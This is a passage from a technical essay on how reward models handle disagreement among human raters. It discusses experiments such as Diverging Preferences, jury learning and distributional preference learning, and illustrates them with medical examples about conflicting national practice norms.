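A medical AI may not be right to reproduce the raters' split. A parent who asks about the same earache on Monday and Tuesday could be told first to wait and then to start amoxicillin, even though the child's condition hadn't changed. If 5% of physicians overlook a dangerous dose, an AI that matched this split would recommend that dose to one patient in twenty. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer, but a developer with pooled data can't easily tell which prompts those are.

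Random answers don't serve the minority very well either. Suppose 60% of users live where doctors follow standard A and 40% where they follow B, and advice is worth 1 to a user if it fits local practice and 0 otherwise. A policy that always gives A has an average utility of 0.6. A policy that matches the split, giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, has an average utility of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. The minority gets suitable advice 40% of the time instead of never, but the majority gets unsuitable advice 40% of the time. Giving each user the local standard would score 1. Brodkey and colleagues use a similar example to show that a policy with information about its users can outperform any fixed mixture of answers.

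So for an individual patient, the consistent answer is usually better. But this is an argument for consistency, not for the majority's standard. Which standard is in the majority may only reflect where the developer recruited raters. And if the majority's norm turns out to be harmful, a consistent policy gives the harmful advice to every patient who asks.

An AI can also be consistent without adopting either standard. It could tell every parent that some countries' guidelines recommend antibiotics at once and others recommend waiting, and ask where the family lives. Pooled training might favour this answer, since few physicians would rank it last, but only if it is among the answers the raters compare.

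## What have experiments on real ratings found?

A reward model that learns vote shares should give nearly equal scores to two answers that divide its raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two datasets, using each rater's individual judgement. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of 12,000 pairs. Leaving aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

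These raters were paid online workers, and their disputes had little to do with professional standards. In a sample of disputed pairs, the most common source of disagreement was how long and detailed an answer should be, which contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in an answer contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

### Large gaps on disputed pairs

The researchers trained two versions of a Bradley-Terry reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. One version learned from the majority's choice on each pair of responses, and the other learned from every rater's choice. On 500 unseen pairs from each dataset, both versions scored the two responses about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

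Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use a small gap to predict that raters would disagree. The table shows how well each kind of model separated strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones. For the Bradley-Terry models, the number is the chance that a random disputed pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
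|---|---|---|
| One score, majority's choices | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| One score, every rater's choices | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Range of scores (best version) | 0.615 | 0.648 |

Two much larger reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, also failed on MultiPref, with results of 0.494 and 0.400. Results below 0.5 mean that disputed pairs had slightly larger score gaps than agreed ones. This can happen because people tend to disagree strongly about very different answers, such as a refusal and a full reply, and reward models often score such answers far apart.

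### Why the gaps didn't shrink

The result for majority labels is expected, because a 3–1 vote and a unanimous vote produce the same label. But a model trained on every rater's choice should give a disputed pair a smaller reward gap than a unanimous one.

In MultiPref, including the dissenting votes roughly halved the reward gaps, both on pairs where raters agreed and on pairs that most raters called a tie. On agreed pairs, the average probability that the model assigned to its own preferred answer fell from 79% with majority labels to 67% with all labels. On ties, it fell from 66% to 58%. A uniform reduction doesn't protect the minority, because a developer could cancel it out by halving λ.

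The way Zhang and colleagues measured the gaps may be part of the explanation. They recorded the probability of whichever answer the model scored higher, which can't be lower than 50%. When raters split evenly on a pair, the gap should be zero, but a model that is off by 0.7 in either direction gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 67%, the same as the average for agreed pairs. An inaccurate model can therefore look as decisive on disputed pairs as on agreed ones.

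Four raters are also too few to distinguish "agreed" pairs from "disputed" ones reliably. If 75% of people would prefer answer A, four raters will be unanimous about a third of the time ($0.75^4 + 0.25^4 = 0.32$). Some pairs with this 75–25 split are therefore labelled "agreed" and others "disputed", depending on which four people happened to rate them.

The theory also assumes that the model has access to people's votes on the pair. On an unseen pair, it has to predict from the text whether they would disagree, and it scores each answer separately. An answer that half of raters love and half hate should get a middling score, but so should one that everybody finds mediocre. The text seems to contain some clues about disagreement, because the models that output a range of scores did better than chance. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) similarly reports that, on the same two datasets, a model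 that predicted a distribution of scores produced several peaks more often where people disagreed more.

Developers sometimes discard ties, even though ties are the clearest evidence that two answers deserve similar scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) ignored them in its MultiPref experiments, where they made up 26% of the ratings.

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with newer reward models. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) still describe smaller reward gaps as the only way a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement. That is true of the formula, but a trained model may not behave that way on a new prompt. If the 2025 result holds for medical answers, a reward model might favour the majority's advice on ear infections about as strongly as it favours calling an ambulance for a stroke. The minority would then have even less influence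 on the policy than its vote share implies.

### Experts and crowd workers

In MultiPref, two ordinary crowd workers and two people screened for expertise judged each pair of answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Yet when Jha ranked the six AI models that had written the answers, the experts' and crowd workers' judgements produced the same order. Similarly, physicians in the North and South had similar averages but disagreed sharply on particular items.

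However, two groups can disagree this often without having different standards. Suppose 80% of crowd workers and 80% of experts would choose answer A. If two experts agree with each other and two crowd workers agree with each other, the two pairs would still pick opposite answers 11% of the time by chance. Jha gives no baseline of this kind, so the 9.2% may not reflect a difference between experts and crowd workers. The study also didn't train a reward model. Jha only conjectures that training would pass the difference on.

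### Five ways to handle disagreement

Ali and colleagues trained AI models using ratings from members of the public in the United States and Germany. Of the 1,095 participants, 563 lived in the United States and 525 in Germany (seven didn't say). Each participant rated five AI answers to questions about gender. They rated every answer on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

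The researchers then trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy itself instead of training a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. These experiments therefore show how the handling of disagreement affects the finished AI, but not what scores a reward model would have learned.

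Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways. They didn't publish the sizes of the resulting training sets, so the middle column gives rough figures based on the totals they did publish (5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers). The last column shows how much training reduced toxicity, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 0 to 1.

| Method | Labels available | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
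| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating at random | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | About 260 | 0.039 |

The estimate in the bottom row is based on raters disagreeing on about 85% of answers. The unanimous set had roughly a twentieth as many labels as the set that kept every rating, so models trained on it would probably have done badly even if disagreement carried no information. Keeping every rating also gave the models three times as many labels as taking the majority's, so the amount of data confounds that comparison too.

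Averaging did much better than majority voting, and the two are easier to compare because they start from the same number of labels. Averaging probably did better because there was often no majority. Each answer had only about three raters using a five-point scale, and if they gave it a 1, a 3 and a 4, the researchers broke the tie at random. Majority voting would then often amount to picking one rater at random, and majority voting and picking a random rater did produce similar results. Averaging uses all the ratings, so it cancels some of the random error.

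These results are a good reason to keep individual ratings, but they don't show that a minority's standard was preserved. Nearly everyone wants less toxicity, so a method that reduces noise helps all the raters. Physicians who disagree about amoxicillin share no such goal for the dose itself. If half of them give the high-dose answer a 5 and the low-dose answer a 1, and the other half do the reverse, both answers average 3. A developer who kept only the averages couldn't distinguish this split from a panel that found both answers mediocre.

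Training on five-point ratings also reduced toxicity more than training on yes-or-no ratings did (by 0.242 compared with 0.198). But the yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

### Training on one group's ratings

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on ratings from different groups, with equal numbers of ratings from each.

| Ratings used for training | Quality tested | Difference |
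|---|---|---|
| Women's rather than men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' rather than conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White rather than Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the choice of raters did change the trained AI, but the effect was modest. For toxicity, switching from men's ratings to women's made less than half as much difference as switching from majority votes to all the ratings.

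The table's scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's own standard for judging the trained models' answers, so they shouldn't be read as a ranking of the groups' judgement. Black and conservative participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did. A model trained on Black or conservative participants' ratings may have learned what they value and then lost points because GPT-4o-mini's standard is different. The researchers checked the scores against two human experts and found 85% agreement, but on only 50 answers.

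In these comparisons, the researchers divided participants by gender, politics and ethnicity, but not by country. They never trained one model on German ratings and another on American ones, although they had enough participants to do so. There were 525 participants in Germany, while the comparison by ethnicity included only 138 who identified as Black.

A regression in the supplement estimates how participants' backgrounds, including their country, affected their ratings of the original answers. An odds ratio below 1 means that Germans were less likely than Americans to give a high rating.

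| Quality | Odds ratio for Germany | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 0.325 |
| Helpfulness | 0.86 | 0.073 |
| Sensitivity and openness | 0.98 | 0.766 |
| Stereotypical bias | 0.89 | 0.119 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.08 | 0.333 |

None of the five is statistically significant. By comparison, the odds ratio for men's toxicity ratings was 0.82, which was significant. (The main text describes this as men rating answers "18% less toxic", but it is the odds of a higher rating that were 18% lower.)

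So Germans and Americans used the scales in much the same way on average. The regression could still miss opposite reactions to particular answers, as could the study of leniency among HealthBench's physicians.

### What clinicians' choices reward

The clinicians who compared AI answers on MOOVE are much closer to an international panel of professionals. Elhassan and colleagues had complete ratings for 5,168 of the 26,804 comparisons and used them to see which features of the answers predicted clinicians' choices. They measured the fit with a pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if they predict every choice perfectly.

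| Features | Pseudo-$R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing or escalating the case | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

Length, clarity and completeness, which Elhassan and colleagues call surface features, explain only slightly more than the safety ratings do, and the two sets overlap in most of what they explain. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-$R^2$ by 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by 0.14.

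Calling completeness "surface" also understates its importance. If an answer about a child's ear infection leaves out when to come back, that omission matters to the child. Only length is purely about presentation, and clinicians did tend to choose the longer answer.

Clinicians rarely chose against their own safety ratings. They rated the chosen answer as less accurate in 2.1% of comparisons and as equally accurate in 36.9%. When they saw a difference in accuracy, they chose the answer they rated more accurate about 97% of the time. Some may have rated an answer generously because they already preferred it. Presentation probably matters most when a clinician considers both answers equally sound.

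The accuracy rating included whether an answer followed up-to-date clinical guidelines. Clinicians presumably had in mind the guidelines they work under, so what the study counts as safety may partly reflect their own practice norms. Elhassan and colleagues report the split between safety and surface features by specialty but not by country, so readers cannot check this.

The study's claims about whole AI models are weaker. Different models were given different tasks, and some were given heart tracings to interpret, on which nearly all answers failed. The analysis of individual choices avoids this problem because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. Some of the reported results also don't match the study's own table. The text says that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. In the table, no model has a negative average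 for harmlessness, and the only one with a negative average for accuracy (−0.09) ranked ninth out of twelve in preference. A figure gives the correlation between preference and harmful answers as −0.61, but the correlation calculated from the table is about −0.06.

Elhassan and colleagues didn't train a reward model on these choices. In a model trained on them, presentation would have an advantage over practice norms, because clinicians everywhere seem to like a full, clear answer, while their norms can conflict. Suppose half the raters come from North and value prescribing at once 1 point more than waiting, on the reward model's scale, while the other half come from South and value waiting 1 point more. All the raters add half a point for the fuller answer.

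If the fuller answer recommends prescribing, 82% of North's raters and 38% of South's choose it, or 60% overall. If it recommends waiting, 38% of North's raters and 82% of South's choose it, which is again 60% overall. The pooled reward model therefore learns to score the fuller answer higher but learns nothing about whether to prescribe. At λ = 0.1, a policy that initially gave both answers equally often would give the fuller one 98% of the time, whichever treatment it recommended.

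### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have trained reward models on ratings by professionals from different countries and compared what the models learned. Researchers have studied professionals' preferences and differences between countries separately. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 7,034 preference examples that physicians had verified, but they wanted to match clinicians' preferences in general, not to compare countries. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes separate reward models for seven countries, trained on PRISM, a dataset of ratings by ordinary participants.

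The missing experiment would need several physicians from each country to judge the same pairs, because one person can't represent a country, as the three American psychiatrists showed. It would also need enough pairs on which national guidelines conflict, such as advice for the woman with a blood pressure of 134/84. Researchers could then analyze those pairs separately and check whether their score gaps are smaller than on questions where the whole panel agrees.

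## Can a model predict each rater and let developers choose the panel?

Developers who record which rater made each judgement can train a model to predict how each rater would judge a new answer, and then decide which raters' predicted judgements should count, instead of pooling all the judgements. The idea grew out of earlier work in which statisticians used the same kind of records to estimate how often each rater was wrong.

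### Correcting raters

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were interested in patient records, where many details are prone to error and there may be no correct version to check them against. Their model assumes that each case has one true answer and that each rater has fixed error rates. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for a statistical programming language, gives the model in modern form. The probability that the true answer $z$ is $k$, given the answers $y_1, \dots, y_J$ of $J$ raters, is

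$$P(z = k \mid y_1, \dots, y_J) \propto \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} \theta_j(y_j \mid k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how common answer $k$ is overall, and $\theta_j(y_j \mid k)$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $y_j$ when the true answer is $k$. Both the true answers and the error rates are unknown at first, so the method starts with a guess, such as the majority's answer to each case, and estimates each rater's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. One physician who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

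This is sensible when there is one true answer, such as whether a patient reported an allergy to penicillin. It goes wrong when raters follow different practice norms. Suppose ten physicians answer yes-or-no questions about whether to prescribe. On 80% of the questions, their countries' guidelines agree, and each physician gives the accepted answer 90% of the time. On the other 20%, six physicians follow one country's guideline and four follow a guideline with the opposite answer, each 90% of the time.

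Because six outvote four, the method takes the larger group's answers as the truth. It estimates that those six are right 90% of the time and that the other four are right only 74% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$). When the physicians then split six to four on a contested question, and yes and no are equally common overall, the log-odds in favour of the majority's answer are

$$6 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} - 4 \ln\frac{0.74}{0.26} \approx 9.0$$

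That is a probability above 99.9%, whereas ordinary pooling would at least have recorded a vote share of 60%. The more faithfully the four physicians follow their guideline, the more errors the method attributes to them. The estimated error rates could still be useful as a warning, since four colleagues from one country would be unlikely to share the same unusual error rate by chance.

### Predicting raters

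*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) keeps raters' differences instead of correcting them. It uses 27,665 social media posts, each labelled as hate speech or not by about three of 18 raters. In its most successful design, a shared language model processes each post, and a separate final layer for each rater predicts that person's label. Training adjusts a rater's layer using only the posts that person labelled, while the shared model learns from everyone's labels. The model can therefore learn a minority view if a rater holds it consistently.

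The table compares this design with a standard classifier and with 18 entirely separate models. The scores are $F_1$, which balances missed cases against false alarms (100 is perfect).

| Design | Predicting the majority's label | Predicting individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
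| Shared model, separate final layers | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

The shared model predicted the majority's label better than the classifier trained for that purpose, and took barely longer to train. Separate models for each rater did worse, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that an international platform could use such a shared model to follow different local values without retraining it for each culture.

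### Jury learning

A model that predicts 18 raters' ratings separately still needs a rule for combining the predictions. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose predictions to combine. Its dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. If ratings of 1 or more count as toxic, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time.

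The model takes the text of a comment, the rater's ID, and the rater's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation. It represents each input as a list of numbers. A language model trained on tweets produces the list for the text, and training on the ratings produces the lists for raters and groups. A network designed for recommender systems then combines the lists to predict a rating, much as a film service predicts how a customer would rate a film. But the film service usually has other customers' ratings of the same film, whereas no one has rated the comment yet.

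The developer then sets the composition of a jury, which has 12 seats by default. One seat might go to any woman and another to a Black conservative. The program fills the seats with randomly chosen raters who fit these descriptions, predicts each one's rating and averages the 12 predictions. It does this for 100 juries with the same composition and takes the median as the verdict:

$$V(x) = \operatorname*{median}_{n = 1, \dots, 100} \; \frac{1}{12} \sum_{j \in J_n} \hat r_j(x)$$

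Here $J_n$ is the $n$-th jury and $\hat r_j(x)$ is the rating the model predicts juror $j$ would give comment $x$. For yes-or-no questions, each jury takes a majority vote instead. The median limits the influence of a few unusual juries. The program also shows how often juries with the same composition disagreed.

On new comments, the predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues also checked 550 comments that had ten raters each. The average of the ten predictions differed from the real average by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

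To see how practitioners would use the method, researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed 16 of the results. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the share they had in the dataset. Their juries reversed the standard classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones on which raters were more divided than usual. However, the comparison changed both the model and the jury's composition. Some decisions might have flipped even with a jury that matched the dataset, so 13.6% may overstate the effect of choosing the jurors.

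Jury learning had mixed results in later tests. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other models on five datasets, including one in which members of the public rated how doctors spoke to patients. Jury learning was often second best, but it did much worse on the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues had used. One possible reason is that jury learning relies on data about individual raters, and only 40% of annotators overlapped between training and testing on that dataset, compared with at least 85% on the others.

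### Twelve seats and one blood pressure

Gordon and colleagues list medical decisions as future work, so this example is hypothetical. A jury has to choose between answer X (a drug now) and answer Y (three months of diet and exercise first) for the woman with a blood pressure of 134/84. The developer has 600 raters, of whom 400 are American, 100 German and 100 British. The model predicts that 85% of the Americans, 25% of the Germans and 10% of the Britons would prefer X.

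Half of the AI's users live in Britain, a quarter in Germany and a quarter in the United States. The woman lives in Leeds. The table shows three ways to fill the seats.

| Seats in proportion to | American | German | British | Average votes for X | Juries with a majority for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 8 | 2 | 2 | 7.5 | About 80% |
| Patients served | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.9 | About 2% |
| The patient's country only | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1.2 | Almost none |

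The first jury recommends the drug and the other two don't, although no physician's predicted opinion has changed. The program can also search for the smallest change in a jury's composition that would reverse its verdict. In the first jury, replacing three Americans with Britons brings the average down to 5.25 votes, so Y wins.

Ordinary pooling gives the same result as the first row, because 62.5% of all the raters prefer X. With a weak KL penalty, a policy trained on the vote shares of either of the first two juries would almost always give the answer that jury prefers.

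Choosing a jury by each country's share of patients is fairer than choosing it by each country's share of raters, but every patient still gets the same advice. American users, who make up a quarter of the total, would now get an answer that most American physicians reject. A jury drawn entirely from the patient's country avoids this, if the AI can find out where she lives.

### Too few ratings

Predicting individual physicians takes a lot of data from each one. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tried their shared model on six emotions, using labels from 82 people, and it outperformed the standard classifier on only two. When they dropped the 29 people with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did so on four, though the differences were small.

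Few physicians will rate 1,000 answers. HealthBench has about 330 marks per physician, and the MOOVE analysis covered about 36 comparisons per clinician. If 5% of items are contested, as in the example of North and South, only about two of those 36 comparisons would show anything about a clinician's norm.

Models can partly make up for having few ratings from each person by using ratings from similar raters. Most people in the toxicity dataset had rated only about 20 comments, and jury learning still predicted their ratings fairly well. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models each group, which worked better than majority labels or a separate model for each person. For physicians, it would make sense to form the groups using only contested items, because agreement across all items would mostly reflect routine cases.

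Another approach is to show a language model some of a rater's past judgements and ask it to predict the next one. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that this predicted individual raters' judgements effectively with only ten examples per person. Developers might therefore learn more about a physician's norm from ten well-chosen contested cases than from hundreds of ordinary ones.

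Using language models to generate the missing ratings is less promising. Xu and colleagues had models play raters from various demographic groups and added the results to the training data. This helped on some datasets but not on the one about doctors' communication.

Borrowing from other raters is risky for small groups. If only three raters come from Estonia, the model may fill the gaps in their data with the opinions of German raters. Jury learning at least makes the shortage visible, because the program does not fill jury seats from a group with too few raters.

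### Seats and stereotypes

Gordon and colleagues' model predicts individuals, so developers can give a seat to "a British physician" without assuming that British physicians all think alike. The program also shows where each juror falls within the range of opinion in their group. When the researchers removed the rater IDs and left only the groups, the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals.

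They didn't run the opposite test, with IDs but no groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Their own study found no benefit from adding groups to a model of individuals. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, later trained a larger language model on five kinds of ratings and got a similar result. A rater's ID improved predictions far more than their age, gender, race and education did, and adding those details to the ID made little difference. Neither the ID nor the details improved predictions for raters who weren't in the training data.

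Those details did not include the rater's country, which may be more informative. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict individual raters' judgements of irony, sarcasm and other features of text. One team that used demographic information found that nationality and ethnicity helped most, but noted the limits of relying on such features.

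A country label is useful for choosing the jury, even if it adds little to the prediction of each juror. But raters who share a label may disagree a lot. When Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity, Krippendorff's $\alpha$ was only 0.33 to 0.44. Medical developers could reduce this disagreement by choosing jurors according to the guideline each physician follows.

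### Who chooses the jury?

Someone has to decide whether Britons should get half the seats, and data can't settle that question. A developer who wanted more drugs recommended could keep swapping raters until the verdict changed, which would take only three swaps in the blood pressure example. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that developers could also do this less deliberately, by weighting raters to predict the majority better and so excluding the people who disagree most.

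Gordon and colleagues reply that ordinary training also has a jury, but one that nobody chose. The jury implied by their toxicity dataset was 74% White. In the medical example, whoever recruited 400 Americans and 100 Britons had already favoured answer X, perhaps without thinking about blood pressure. This is a good reply to anyone who regards pooling as neutral, but it doesn't show that an explicit choice will be fair. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try alternatives. It would also help if developers set the rule for assigning seats before they saw any verdicts.

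Coyne counts jury learning among the methods that give raters authority, which would require a random or representative sample of the population. Twelve British physicians aren't a representative sample of British patients, but they know how British doctors treat a blood pressure reading of 134/84, which is a better reason to consult them. On a purely factual question, such as whether two drugs interact dangerously, the jury should consist of the people who know most about it, wherever they work.

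The decision to follow British practice for a British patient is still the developer's. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its raters as independent while keeping control of the result, so that blame for harm seems to shift to them. Gordon and colleagues see a similar danger and say the organisation deploying a model stays accountable for its decisions. A developer who decided the make-up of the 12-seat jury can't blame the jurors for the verdict, especially since they never saw the case and the model only predicted their votes.

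## Can a reward model report the spread of opinion instead of one score?

Jury learning requires a record of which rater made each judgement, and many datasets don't include one. Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed as a remedy for hidden context, works with anonymous comparisons. Its reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Ideally, the range is wide where raters judged by different standards and narrow where they agreed.

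### How the model learns a spread

In the mean-and-variance version, the model gives each answer $y$ a mean score $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(y)$, which together describe a bell curve. To predict a comparison, the method treats each answer's score as a random draw from its curve, and the higher draw wins. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the preferred answer wins:

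$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y^+)-\mu(y^-)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y^+)^2+\sigma(y^-)^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, used where the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will choose the better answer. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64%. DPL can therefore represent a divided vote with wider distributions as well as with closer means.

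The categorical version replaces the bell curve with ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and learns a probability $p_i(y)$ for each. Its loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i(y^+)\,p_j(y^-)\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if score $i$ is higher than score $j$, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. This version can put half the probability near the top and half near the bottom, which a bell curve can't do.

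Unlike an error bar, the spread of opinion doesn't shrink as data accumulates. If 60% of physicians always prescribe in a given situation and 40% never do, a million comparisons will give a more precise estimate of the split, but the physicians will still disagree.

To summarise how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues define

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}$$

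The numerator is how much the mean scores differ between answers, and the denominator is that amount plus the average spread of scores within an answer. An $r^2$ of 1 would mean that the text of the answers accounts for all the variation in scores. Lower values mean that more of the variation comes from something that isn't in the model's input.

### A test with mixed instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried DPL on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters compared chatbot answers. Raters were told to choose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. In the combined data, the instruction is hidden context.

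| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

$r^2$ was lower on the mixed data in both versions. But the two versions gave such different values for the same data that a single value means little on its own. The categorical version gave 0.63 for the helpfulness data, and someone who saw only that number couldn't tell whether raters had followed one instruction or several.

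In the original dataset, prompts that invited harmful behaviour mostly came with harmlessness ratings, so the models could infer the rating instruction from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. Differences in practice norms could be hidden in the same way. If Danish physicians mostly judge prompts in Danish, a model could infer their norms from the language, and their disagreement with American physicians won't appear as spread.

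### Scoring by the low end of the range

A developer could use the spread to rank answers by a low quantile instead of the mean. The 1% quantile is the score that an answer exceeds in 99% of draws, which for a bell curve is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. An answer with a high mean and a wide spread then ranks below one with a slightly lower mean and a narrower spread.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful. They also checked how often each reward model picked the more helpful of two answers to ordinary prompts. All the models in the table learned from the combined data.

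| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Harmful answers often scored well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so their scores had wide spreads and low quantiles. Part of the fall from 32.1% to 13.4% only made up for the categorical model doing worse than standard training when ranked by its mean. The standard model ranked the harmful answer higher on 47 pairs, compared with 25 for the categorical model and 38 for the mean-and-variance model when both were ranked by a low quantile. These figures describe only the reward models' rankings, because the team didn't train a chatbot with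 those models.

### A painkiller that one country has withdrawn

Suppose a panel of physicians scores two answers to a patient who asks what to take for severe pain from a kidney stone. One answer recommends metamizole, a strong painkiller that is common in Germany and Spain but that American regulators withdrew because it can cause a rare, dangerous blood disorder. In this example, 90% of the physicians score that answer 9 out of 10, and the remaining 10%, who work where metamizole is unavailable, score it 1. The other answer recommends paracetamol, which every physician scores 6 because they consider it acceptable but not ideal.

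| Ranking rule | Metamizole | Paracetamol | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.2 | 6 | Metamizole |
| 1% quantile | 1 | 6 | Paracetamol |
| 20% quantile | 9 | 6 | Metamizole |

The choice of quantile determines how large a minority must be to block an answer. At 1%, six physicians on a panel of 600 can block it, even if they rated carelessly, while at 20%, an objection shared by 10% of the panel has no influence.

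The spread also doesn't identify which raters object. A patient in Berlin gets paracetamol because of a rule in another country. If users are divided among countries in the same proportions as the panel, recommending paracetamol to everyone is worth 6 on average, and recommending metamizole to everyone is worth 8.2. Giving each patient the better answer under local norms would be worth 8.7, but a model can't do that from the spread alone.

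Low-quantile scoring tends to favour bland or defensive answers. Advice to "see a doctor" violates nobody's practice norm, so its ratings have a narrow spread and it may outrank specific advice that would have relieved the pain. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with an adjustable risk setting, and likewise predicts that putting more weight on the worst outcomes will make responses more conservative.

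Caution across several scores doesn't always make answers worse. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, applied it to the criteria in medical rubrics instead of to raters. An AI judge marked each answer on 5 to 17 criteria, and training rewarded a soft minimum of the standardised marks $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$:

$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\right)$$

For small $k$ this is close to the average, and for large $k$ it approaches the lowest mark. The largest model they trained this way scored 0.254 on HealthBench, compared with 0.207 when training averaged the marks and 0.242 when it used one overall grade from the judge, so the advantage over the best alternative was small. In a single run with a smaller model, accuracy and completeness improved, but communication and instruction-following got worse.

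Countries' norms are harder to reconcile than rubric criteria such as accuracy and completeness, which one answer can meet together. If one country's norms call for prescribing a drug and another's call for withholding it, no answer can satisfy both. A soft minimum over countries would therefore push the model towards a compromise or a hedge.

Montero and colleagues also tested what happens when one criterion's marks are unreliable. A strict minimum gave that criterion about 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 1.2 times for the soft minimum. A developer who wants to protect minorities has some reason to avoid the strictest rule, because it also gives mistaken marks more weight.

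### Why comparisons don't settle the spread

In the painkiller example, the physicians' scores were known, but DPL has only their choices, and 90% choose metamizole. The mean-and-variance model can fit these choices by giving metamizole a mean 1.28 higher than paracetamol's, with a standard deviation of 1 for metamizole and almost 0 for paracetamol. Paracetamol then has the higher 1% quantile. But the model fits the choices equally well if the two standard deviations are swapped, and metamizole then has both the higher mean and the higher 1% quantile.

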